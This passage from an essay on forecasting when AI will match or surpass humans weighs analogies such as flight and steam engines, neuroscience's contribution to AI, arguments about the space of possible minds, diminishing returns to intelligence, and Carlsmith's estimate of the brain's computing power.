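He works through one property, the ability to learn from little data. The psychologists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland estimate that a language model learns from about a hundred thousand times more text than a person reads in a lifetime, according to Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026). A person who needed that much practice could hardly function, but a machine might still work. Aeroplanes work well, even though a bird that used energy as wastefully would soon die.

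In his repaired version, based partly on work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Kokotajlo first argues that fast learning is necessary. There is plenty of data on driving trucks or answering customers' calls, but very little on leading an army or running a particular company. By the time a slow learner had enough experience, it would have made many damaging mistakes and the world would have changed.

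This is a serious argument, although a machine does not have to learn everything at the same speed. Science and Culture Today reports that a chatbot told once that Jane's sister Mary has a new baby named Allen can say who Allen's aunt is. It loses that fact when the conversation ends, unless its makers have given it a separate store for old conversations. Running a company might require a machine that learns this quickly and also remembers what it learns.

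The repaired argument then needs reasons to think that fast learning will not come soon. Kokotajlo gave three: researchers have failed for decades to match how fast people learn; networks learn from less data as they grow, but on the trend he sketches they would still be worse than people after growing several hundredfold or more; and searching for a better architecture as evolution did would take far too much computing. He called this a good argument but did not accept it, because he had made up its factual claims to see what would persuade him, and some seemed false.

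Later in 2021, the program EfficientZero reached typical human scores on a set of Atari video games after about two hours of play on each. Video games have clear rules and scores, so this is weak evidence about running a company, but it counts against the idea that researchers were permanently stuck. Kokotajlo also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case against flying machines based on birds' energy efficiency or their control in the air. Both arguments would have been wrong, because aircraft did not need to match birds' efficiency and control was easier to achieve than the argument assumed.

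### How good a guide flight is

Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence that AI will arrive soon after computers reach the lifetime anchor. It is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded. He wanted someone to study every attempt to build a machine with an obvious counterpart in nature, and thought the results would be strong evidence for early AI if flight proved typical.

Flight also has a simple measure of success, since a machine either stays in the air or doesn't. Physics then explains why engines matter so much. In level flight,

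power needed = weight × speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag).

An aeroplane about the size and speed of the Wrights' first, with a mass of 340 kilograms and a speed of 13 metres a second, needs 340 × 9.8 × 13 ÷ 8, or about 5,400 watts, if its lift is eight times its drag. Its engine must also supply whatever power the propellers waste. An engine too heavy for its power can never meet this requirement. Nobody has a similar formula for the network size or training time needed for AGI. Kokotajlo concedes that he left both terms vague and gave no argument that they are decisive, though he points to plenty of evidence that larger networks perform better.

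Knowledge mattered too. A century before the Wrights, the English engineer George Cayley worked out that a fixed wing could provide lift while something else pushed the machine forward. The Wrights watched birds twist their wings to keep their balance, built a glider that did the same, and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had an engine with about four times the power of theirs at a similar weight, but his machine crashed into the Potomac River twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

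Langley's failure is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, because the Wrights succeeded within days of it. But it shows that a good engine did not make the rest of the machine easy to build. Building an aeroplane required understanding wings, which is much less than understanding birds. Engineers still lack a comprehensive theory of flapping flight, according to a history of flapping aircraft that Kokotajlo cites.

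### Steam engines, vaccines and fusion

The steam engine is a clearer example of building before theory. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine by 1712, but physicists did not formulate the laws of thermodynamics until around 1850, partly to explain how such engines worked. Newcomen did know from earlier experiments that the atmosphere presses down with great force, and his engine relied on it. Beyond that, he needed a great deal of tinkering, which was practical because anyone could see whether an engine pumped water out of a mine.

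The history of vaccines offers evidence for both sides. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses or antibodies. He could do so because cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protects people against smallpox. Researchers had no equivalent for HIV. They identified the virus in the early 1980s, and in 1984 American officials hoped to begin testing a vaccine within about two years. More than forty years later there is still no licensed vaccine, although immunologists know far more than Jenner did.

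Nuclear fusion counts more against Shorty's argument than against Longs's. The Sun is an existence proof, and by 1939 physicists understood the main reactions that power it. By the 1950s they also knew the key variables: the temperature and density of the fuel and how long it holds its heat. Yet after some seventy years of work, no fusion power station supplies a grid. The Sun's gravity holds its fuel together, and engineers can't copy that. Fusion shows that an existence proof and knowledge of the key variables can still leave the date very uncertain. It does not show that understanding has to come first, since here it did come first and was not enough.

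The atomic bomb is a better example for the critics. Without a theory of how nuclei split, nobody would have known that separating the rare form of uranium was worth the vast expense. Trial and error could not have led to the bomb, because the early steps produce nothing that looks like progress.

The history of computers, however, supports the view that engineers can build intelligence without understanding the brain. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described the design on which modern computers are based. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the only work he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper on nerve cells as logic devices. Engineers then improved computers for decades with little help from neuroscience, and the machines far outdid people at arithmetic.

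In these cases, inventors progressed faster than theory when they could test many versions cheaply and easily recognise a better one. In much of machine learning, researchers can likewise train a network, measure its errors, change something and try again. Work that people can judge only after several years, such as leading an organisation well, allows far fewer trials. If AGI requires skill at such work, the steam engine may be a poor guide to how soon AGI will arrive.

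### What an engineer would need to know

People mean different things by "understanding the brain". In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2020) distinguishes understanding what a circuit usefully does from understanding how it does it. His example, which he took from a history of neuroscience without checking it, is a cluster of about thirty neurons in the lobster's digestive system. Neuroscientists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades but still can't fully explain how it works. Its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code.

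Evolved mechanisms can be baffling even in electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip by repeatedly keeping the versions that did best at a task. The winner used only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few, and it worked differently on other chips of the same model. It apparently depended on electrical side effects that a human designer would have tried to avoid. Byrnes expects neurons to be full of such side effects, so he doubts that anyone will soon fully explain even the simplest worm's nervous system.

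He nevertheless thinks people can discover what any useful circuit is for and write a program that does the same job. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so a circuit that helps them should have a purpose people can understand. He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as fairly uniform and as learning to predict events and choose rewarding actions. He is less confident about the older regions that control instincts, because an instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, with no simple reason behind it. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons.

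If most of what the neocortex stores is learned, engineers can also separate its learning rule from what it has learned. Similar brain tissue learns Finnish in one child and Japanese in another. To build a machine that learns languages, an engineer would need the rule that both children use, or another rule as good, but not a map of where the Finnish child stores her verbs. Gradient descent, a learning rule for artificial networks, fits on one line, but a large network trained with it has many billions of weights. A neuroscientist who wants to explain everything in an adult brain has to explain the equivalent of all those weights and the cells that hold them, while an engineer may need only the equivalent of the one line and a suitable architecture.

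This makes the critics' premise less plausible, but it doesn't show that the rule will be easy to find. Neuroscientists have not agreed on how the brain adjusts its connections, and Byrnes's principle is only that a useful circuit has an explanation people can find. A rhythm is easy to specify, but nobody can yet describe creativity precisely enough to program it, which was Deutsch's complaint. Byrnes himself described his sense that AGI might come within a few decades as a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He acknowledged that many neuroscientists, some of whom know far more than he does, expect the study of the brain to take centuries. He thinks they are probably right about the task they have in mind, explaining every calculation and how the cells carry it out.

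### Machines that their makers do not understand

Engineers have built capable systems without knowing the brain's learning rule or understanding what their own systems have learned. ChatGPT's makers can see every connection and weight in it, but according to The Transmitter, this has not given anyone a deep understanding of how it works. The cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield also still finds it "mysterious" in some respects how deep learning gets its results, according to Reason's *A Cognitive Neuroscientist's Take on How AI Models Think* (2026).

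Language is the most striking case. In 1637 René Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever someone said to it. The linguist Noam Chomsky called this ability the *creative aspect of language use*. People produce new sentences that suit the situation without any stimulus forcing them to. In 2006 Chomsky admitted that "we are as far today as Descartes was three centuries ago" from explaining it (quoted in Sripada, 2026, *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*), and he thought science might never do so. Less than twenty years later, language models were answering almost anything people typed, in prose readers could barely tell from a human's.

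Chomsky's remark concerned understanding, and he may still be right about people. But machines now hold open-ended conversations even though linguists have not explained how humans do it, so anyone who inferred in 2006 that the explanation had to come first would have been wrong. This is more direct evidence than the example of aeroplanes because it concerns a mental ability that experts regarded as deeply mysterious. It refutes the general rule that nobody can build such an ability before understanding it.

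Critics can still defend a narrower rule, that engineers need to understand an ability before they can build it if they have nothing to train a system on. People have written so much that a network can learn to continue text without anyone knowing what makes a good sentence. Science and Culture Today remarks that a system trained on the record of human thought will naturally produce text that sounds like thinking. Other abilities may leave no comparable record. Nobody has written down most of what a good surgeon feels through her hands, or the false starts that led to most discoveries. For such abilities, engineers would need either another source of training, such as practice that can be scored, or some understanding of how the ability works.

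### What AI took from neuroscience

However, AI drew on some knowledge of the brain from the start. Most importantly, it borrowed the idea that a network stores knowledge in the strengths of its connections. The Transmitter lists several later borrowings. Convolutional networks, which recognise images by looking for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, are modelled on the visual cortex. *Dropout*, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, resembles the way synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal.

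In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience "an important driver of progress" in AI. They were arguing for more research funding, which gave them a motive to emphasise neuroscience's contribution. But the paper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, who were well placed to know where their own ideas came from.

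The *transformer*, the architecture that researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies ChatGPT, borrows less from the brain. Before then, many researchers handled language with recurrent networks, in which activity loops back, somewhat as it does in brain circuits, so that the network keeps a trace of earlier words. These networks were difficult to train on long texts because the error signal had to travel back through every step. If it shrank by 10% at each of 100 steps, less than 0.003% of it would reach the first word.

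Transformers, which did more for language models than any other step, have no such loops and took AI further from the brain. A transformer receives the whole text at once, with a tag that marks each word's position, and calculates how strongly each pair of words is related. Researchers call this calculation "attention", but The Transmitter notes that it has little in common with what psychologists mean by the word and would be awkward to carry out with neurons. A transformer also has no internal way to track time, so it needs help from another program to wait ten seconds before answering.

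In October 2026, neuroscientists were still arguing about how much their field had contributed to AI. Duarte (2026), in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, wrote that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". He traced citations between the two fields and found a real and growing but narrow connection, consisting largely of tools. The Transmitter also published a reply suggesting that citations may underestimate the influence, since people carried ideas from one field to the other. Another reply, listed in The Transmitter's *Machine learning*, argued that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain.

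The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method by which a program learns from the difference between expected and actual reward. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found that certain brain cells signal the same difference, but Sutton and Barto had developed their method independently. Such similarities suggest that engineers and evolution can arrive at the same solution separately, which makes it more plausible that people can build intelligence without copying the brain.

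The borrowed ideas were also simple, and the earliest date from the 1940s, when neuroscientists knew far less than they do now. A rough understanding of the brain was enough to start the field, and engineers made much of the later progress by departing from it. This weakens the claim that they need a full account of the brain, but they may still need to borrow something for the abilities that AI lacks. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Anthony Zador discussed how the evolution and development of animal brains might inspire AI that learns from less data, the property Kokotajlo chose for his example. The Transmitter also interviewed David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google and Meta, in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). A caption in the interview suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience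 may still have insights to offer AI in the long term.

### Explaining the mind after building a machine

If AI can help neuroscience, people may come to understand the mind partly by building machines, much as physicists learned about heat from steam engines. Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, thinks this has begun. He grants that building something does not guarantee understanding it. But a researcher can examine the inside of a working model, damage parts of it, retrain it and compare it with others far more freely than they could with a living person's brain. Even if people and language models produce sentences in quite different ways, the models show one way a physical system can do it.

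Sripada thinks it more likely that people and models share some principles. In that case, explaining the models would bring researchers close to explaining human thought. On Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), he defended this view using methods that cognitive scientists use to study people. The evidence so far is mostly about what models can do, but two systems can give the same answers for different reasons.

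Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, agrees that AI may make a mechanistic account of the mind possible but does not expect that account to be simple. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA seemed to hold a conversation by repeating people's words back to them with small changes, and anyone who learned this could see how simple the program was. But researchers who look inside a modern model find as much complexity as its behaviour suggests. Neuroskeptic expects explanations of the human mind to be similarly complex. If so, neuroscientists will be able to experiment on AI models more easily than on brains, but this may not make the brain much easier to explain.

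## Whether there are many ways to be intelligent besides the brain's

Engineers can build intelligence without understanding the brain only if some other design would also work. Many AI researchers think the brain is one of a vast number of designs that could produce intelligence, so someone who doesn't know how it works is ignorant of only one. They also see no reason why intelligence couldn't exceed the human level.

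### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (1984) argued against drawing a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and explain the differences by their software-like designs. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) uses Sloman's phrase to cover the animals on Earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but didn't, and every kind of AI that people might build.

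In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the idea that there are many possible kinds of mind with a map of them. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes a description of the map, in which a "tiny little circle" holds all humans, a larger but still tiny one holds all biological life, and other minds fill the rest. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* points out that humans sit close together because they all have the same brain parts. The term "artificial intelligence" covers everything outside the human circle, so most questions about what AI can do have no single answer.

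Yudkowsky also put the argument in numbers, in a passage that a reader quotes under the forum post *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (MinibearRex, 2012). A trillion bits are enough to completely describe any one of up to 2 to the trillionth power minds. A claim that all of these minds have some property is false if even one lacks it, whereas a claim that at least one has it needs only a single example.

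This is a good reason to distrust a claim that "no machine could ever do that" when it comes without proof, but it doesn't weaken an impossibility proof like Turing's from 1936, which covers all programs, however many there are. A critic who only lists the differences between brains and today's networks has not addressed the other possible designs. To show that superhuman AI is impossible, the critic would need an argument that covers those designs too, which Landgrebe and Smith tried to provide.

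The number of possible minds can also mislead us about how many ways there are to be intelligent. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining one whose favourite number is N, copying it, and changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1. He can repeat this forever, but the resulting minds are all equally clever and differ in nothing important. An infinite space of minds could consist entirely of such near-copies, along with programs that do nothing useful.

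To get from a large space to a forecast that AI will surpass people, one needs three more claims:

- Good designs are common enough to be worth looking for.
- People's methods of search can find one.
- A design that people find will beat them at nearly everything, and not just at a few tasks.

### How common good designs are

Good designs can be enormously numerous and still be a tiny fraction of all possible designs. Suppose 1,000 on-off switches specify a design, so that there are about 10³⁰¹ possible designs. If one in 10¹⁰⁰ is intelligent, there are about 10²⁰¹ intelligent designs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But an engineer who had tested a trillion random designs a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁰, and would almost certainly have found no intelligent ones.

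Animals give some evidence about how common good designs for intelligence are. Octopuses and crows, cited earlier as evidence that fairly clever animals can evolve without extraordinary luck, also have brains very different from ours. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Birds lack mammals' six-layered neocortex, yet a raven solves problems with about two billion neurons in a brain of some 14 grams. Even a honeybee, with just under a million neurons, can learn to choose whichever of two patterns matches one it has just seen, and then apply the rule to new patterns. So at least some learning and problem-solving doesn't depend on the layout of the human brain.

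These brains are less independent of one another than they look because, as Shulman also notes in a set of slides, their nervous systems share an ancient origin. Octopuses and crows therefore show that several arrangements of neurons work, but not that anything other than neurons will.

No other animal has reached the human level either. The psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that human and animal minds differ sharply in nearly every domain, from reasoning about space to deceiving others, and that language and culture cannot fully explain the difference. If they are right, we know of only one route to human intelligence, even though crows and octopuses became clever by other routes. They also insisted that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, so they regarded the difference as something for scientists to explain.

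The essay *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* uses the same animals to argue that the space of minds is much less varied than Sloman thought. People can often understand and predict what a crow or an octopus will do. If there were countless very different ways to be intelligent, evolution would be unlikely to keep arriving at similar ones, and ChatGPT would be even less likely to seem so familiar. But ChatGPT learned from human writing, so its familiarity is weak evidence. Animals on Earth also face similar problems, such as finding food and avoiding predators, and solve them with similar cells, so we would expect their minds to be similar even if very different minds were possible.

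*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) gives another reason to think good designs are rare. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints that any general intelligence must meet, whatever it is made of. One is *symbol grounding*, the requirement that a system's symbols connect to things in the world, not only to other symbols. He infers that no single improvement in architecture can produce AGI.

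If half of all designs met each of these 23 constraints, independently of the others, only one design in about 8.4 million would meet them all. But Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study, which makes it hard to separate what every intelligence needs from what people happen to have. Some of his reasons concern a social role more than an ability. He notes that an agent with ungrounded symbols could not be a witness or sign a contract, but a machine might prove theorems without being fit to testify. He examines only six of the constraints in depth and expects some of the 23 to prove less fundamental than they seem.

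### Whether networks come to resemble brains

Artificial networks allow a more direct test of whether there are many ways to be intelligent, because engineers build and train them without copying a brain in detail. If the networks still end up working much as brains do, there may be only a few good ways to solve the problems they share.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues recorded from neurons in the visual systems of two macaques while the monkeys looked at 5,760 pictures of objects. They also designed and trained artificial networks to recognise objects, without using the recordings. They checked how well a weighted sum of a network's artificial neurons predicted the activity at each recording site for pictures that weren't used to set the weights. The best network's top layer predicted about half of the variation that any model could have explained in the highest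 visual area. Networks that were better at recognising objects were generally also better at predicting the neurons' activity, although nobody had selected them for predicting it.

Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues found something similar for language in 2021, when they compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to sentences. In some of the data, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that the researchers estimated could be explained. The models that predicted the next word best also tended to predict the brain activity best.

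In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and their colleagues challenged these results by reanalysing the same language data. Brain activity changes slowly, so two sentences that a person reads close together produce similar recordings whatever they mean. When the researchers divided neighbouring sentences between the data used to fit the predictions and the data used to test them, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. A high score can therefore come from the design of the experiment and have little to do with language.

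In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues made a broader objection about vision, that a network can predict the activity of neurons well while relying on quite different features from the brain. They argued that researchers should change one feature at a time and see whether people and networks respond alike. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues had already done this with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a standard network. That network recognised ordinary photographs very well, so there is more than one way to recognise them.

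In 2024 Minyoung Huh and his colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are coming to represent the world in the same way. They tested whether the items that one network represents as most alike are also the most alike in another. Among 78 vision networks, the more capable ones were more similar to one another by this measure. Better language models were also more similar to vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 means complete agreement. Huh's group said they didn't know whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences.

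They suggested that a system has fewer workable solutions to choose from when it must do many tasks than when it must do one. If so, general minds may be more alike than the range of possible minds suggests. That would count against there being many ways to be intelligent, but it would also mean engineers could arrive at the brain's solution without copying it. So far the evidence supports only partial similarity, mostly in vision and language, where the networks learned from pictures people took and text people wrote.

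### Whether people can find a better design

One reader of MinibearRex's post distinguished all possible AIs from those that a few tens of thousands of researchers could produce in the near future. The reader called the range of possible AIs practically boundless, but only those the researchers could produce soon matter to a forecast for the next ten years. Another reader was interested in how far the minds that could be invented overlap with those that could evolve, but could think of no compelling argument either way.

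Yampolskiy describes a search that would eventually find every mind. Any program is a string of 0s and 1s, which can be read as a whole number, so the search starts at some number, checks whether the program it stands for is a mind, and goes on to the next. This would take far too long, and the check is also a problem, because Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, such as being intelligent. One can get around this by giving each program a time limit, but the search would then reject minds that are slow to show what they can do.

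Real searches do better than this when small improvements show up in the results. If the engineer with the 1,000 switches has a score that rises whenever she sets one correctly, she can flip one switch at a time, keep every change that helps, and finish after about 1,000 tests, even though there are as many possible settings as before. Shulman and Bostrom included this kind of smooth path in what it would mean for intelligence to be easy to evolve. Gradient descent also needs one, because it can only follow small steps that reduce the error.

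Nobody knows whether a series of small improvements can lead from today's networks to AI that surpasses people. Gradient descent has found networks that converse and recognise pictures, so parts of the space of possible networks are easier to search than its size alone might suggest. But because gradient descent works by small improvements, it may never find a better network if every route to it passes through worse ones.

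Researchers can also search too narrowly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) criticizes the field for concentrating on models that predict text one piece at a time. Shared tools and tests make this convenient, but the paper argues that it keeps researchers refining one kind of design when another kind might be better. It calls for more work on *world models*, which learn to predict how a situation will change and can use the predictions to plan. If the paper is right, a near-term forecast depends less on how many designs are possible than on how many different ones laboratories seriously try.

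### Designs that are better only at some things

The search may also succeed but produce an intelligence that is much better at some tasks than others. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes the difference between animals and language models to the pressures that shaped them. Natural selection tested animals on many tasks at once, in a world where failure could be fatal. Developers train language models mainly to imitate human text, then to earn rewards on particular problems and to please users. Failing at a task such as counting the letters in a word isn't fatal to a model, so Karpathy expects the abilities of such models to be much more uneven than those of animals.

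He overstates how harshly nature punishes failure, since animals survive with plenty of weaknesses, but a design shaped by different pressures will probably have different strengths. Sloman, too, later wrote that each architecture must be judged against the demands of a particular environment, and that such comparisons usually show trade-offs rather than one best architecture.

Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of the technology magazine WIRED, doubts superhuman AI mainly because of trade-offs between abilities. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) accepts that machines will exceed people in many respects, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He notes that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything physical.

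A new design's chance of beating people at every mental ability depends on whether those abilities are independent. If human intelligence consisted of 20 independent abilities, and the design had an even chance of beating people at each, its chance of beating them at all 20 would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. But abilities are rarely independent, because anything that makes a system learn faster improves many of them together. Its makers can also work on the weak ones, or combine several designs in one system that passes each problem to whichever part handles it best.

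Kelly's rule that a general-purpose device can't outperform specialised ones is also too weak to support his conclusion. To surpass human intelligence, a machine has to beat people, which it can do even if a specialised machine beats it at every task. An ordinary laptop is slower at any given calculation than a chip built only for that calculation, but it still beats people at practically all calculations. Kelly's comparison with physical machines does show that combining many strengths in one device may take a long time, even after separate devices have all of them.

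### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kelly shares Yudkowsky's picture of a large space of possible minds with humans in one corner, but he argues that if minds differ in so many directions, "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expects machines to be like alien minds, different from ours but not superior to them.

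The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend the same point more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. Turning this into one number requires deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and they see no non-arbitrary way to decide.

Suppose a machine scores 95 at mathematics and 40 at running a project, and a person scores 60 at both. The machine wins by 67.5 to 60 if the two count equally but loses by 60 to 51 if mathematics counts for only a fifth of the total, and neither weighting is the true one. Comparison is also difficult because the abilities that a test measures can group together differently even in close relatives such as chimpanzees and humans. When psychologists gave the same 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old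 children, an ability for spatial problems appeared in both species. The chimpanzees' other results reflected one further ability, but the children's reflected two, one for physical problems and one for social ones.

This objection defeats forecasts that depend on a single quantity called intelligence, including a curve that shows it doubling every few years, but it doesn't defeat every comparison. If one system does better than another at every task, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. In the example, a machine that scored 95 and 80 would beat the person under any weighting. The definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring this because it covers nearly all intellectual tasks, so it doesn't need a single scale. The only room for argument is over which tasks matter, since "nearly all" allows some exceptions.

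Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. For some single abilities we are not, since squirrels and calculators, which are his own examples, exceed us. It is still conceivable that no possible mind is better than ours at everything together, but his only evidence is the claim that every physical quantity has a limit. A limit can be far above what humans reach, as the limit on speed is far above the speed of a running human.

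Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *strange* if it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They argue that a silly mistake by such a system doesn't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as our inability to sense electric fields in water doesn't show that we lack it. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that the system can do anything else. High scores may go together with other abilities in people, but that connection may not hold for a machine.

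Goldfeder and his colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it. An ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily. In their view, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

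According to Goldfeder's group, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could generate. They said the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder's group answered that people have neither kind of generality, because a real brain has limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

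Much of this dispute is about what "general" should mean, since one side describes a brain with unlimited resources and the other a brain with the resources it has. Goldfeder's group also relies on the *No Free Lunch* theorem, according to which no learning method is best on average over all possible problems. For example, there are eight sequences of three binary digits, and every opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. Any rule for predicting the last digit from the first two is therefore right in four of the eight. A method can do better only if some patterns are more common than others.

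In the real world some are, as Guerzhoy pointed out about human behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that no mind can excel at all imaginable problems, but not that one machine couldn't excel at all the problems people work on. Goldfeder and his colleagues don't claim it does. They want AI that can "exceed humans at any task humans can do" by learning quickly, and that can also learn useful tasks people can't do. They object to making a single system do everything at once, such as folding both proteins and laundry. Their paper can be cited against AGI as a goal, but not as evidence that AI won't surpass people.

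### Diminishing returns to intelligence

One can accept that machines may become far more intelligent than people and still doubt that this would achieve much. In the Bloomberg column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) argues that each further gain in intelligence will probably achieve less than the last. His example is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos, with many of the best physicists alive, accounted for about 4% of the cost, while about 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium.

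Mukunda's broader reason is that people apply intelligence first to problems that give fast and clear feedback, as in mathematics and programming. The problems that remain are those where intelligence helps least. To cure cancer, for example, researchers have to wait for the results of experiments, as Deutsch and Pinker also pointed out. Kelly calls the neglect of such limits "thinkism". Discoveries also become harder as the easy ones run out. Mukunda cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

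*Amdahl's law*, which Mukunda mentions, gives the size of the effect when only part of a process speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, five spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast cuts the thinking to about two days, but the drug still takes just over five years, so the whole process is less than twice as fast. If better thinking also made most of the experiments unnecessary, leaving only one year of waiting, the process would be almost ten times as fast. The benefit depends heavily on how much of the waiting a cleverer researcher could avoid, and Mukunda allows that intelligence might improve the hit rate.

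Progress can be rapid despite diminishing returns. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring, and a company with an AI that can do research could expand its staff more cheaply by copying it. Mukunda himself cites a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought. Even assuming that returns to software research will fall, they estimate a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit three years of progress into one.

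Mukunda's argument is mostly about what superhuman AI could do and how quickly, and less about whether anyone will build it. A machine that beat every oncologist at choosing experiments would have surpassed them in intelligence even if the experiments took twenty years. His argument still affects forecasts that assume AI will speed up its own development, because slower returns from that work would delay later machines. It also affects forecasts that define surpassing people by contributions to science, since a lack of laboratories could delay those contributions long after a machine was clever enough to make them.

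### What the range of designs gives a forecaster

The argument from possible minds is most useful against claims that superhuman AI is impossible. If someone shows that language models can never reason about causes, or that nobody can copy a brain, that result applies only to those designs. A forecaster who thought superhuman AI was impossible because one such design fails should raise her estimate that it will eventually be built.

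Whether there are many ways to be intelligent should hardly affect an estimate of AI's chances of surpassing people in the next ten years. Two researchers can agree completely about which kinds of minds are possible and still disagree completely about when AI will surpass people, because one thinks a better design is a few improvements away from today's networks and the other thinks nobody is working on the right kind of design. Nobody has measured how far today's networks are from such a design.

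## What is known of the brain's computing and what it implies about dates

Some forecasters try to date AGI by estimating how much computing the brain does, what it would cost to train a machine on that scale, and when somebody will be able to afford it. Ignorance about the brain then widens the range of dates they forecast.

As Kurzweil pointed out, even a large error in the estimate may move the date only a little. Suppose the true requirement could lie anywhere within a factor of 10,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing used to train the largest systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace it grows 10,000-fold in

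log 10,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 6.6 years.

If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, an increase by the same factor would take about 27 years. Both figures depend on the assumption that computing power is the only thing missing.

### Estimating the brain's operations per second

The most thorough estimate is in Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do every mental task the brain does, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find how many would be enough for a new one, though a better design might need far fewer.

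His main method counts the electrical pulses, or spikes, that arrive at the brain's synapses. He multiplied three quantities:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith used a much lower firing rate than the roughly 100 spikes per second often assumed in earlier estimates, mainly because spikes use energy. According to one study he relied on, neurons averaging 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike simply raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, since a computer can do that with one addition. The upper figure of 100 FLOPs per spike allows for the way the effect builds up and fades, and for details he might have missed. He assumed that learning and the decision to fire would fit within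 the same range, and that the brain's other signals would add little.

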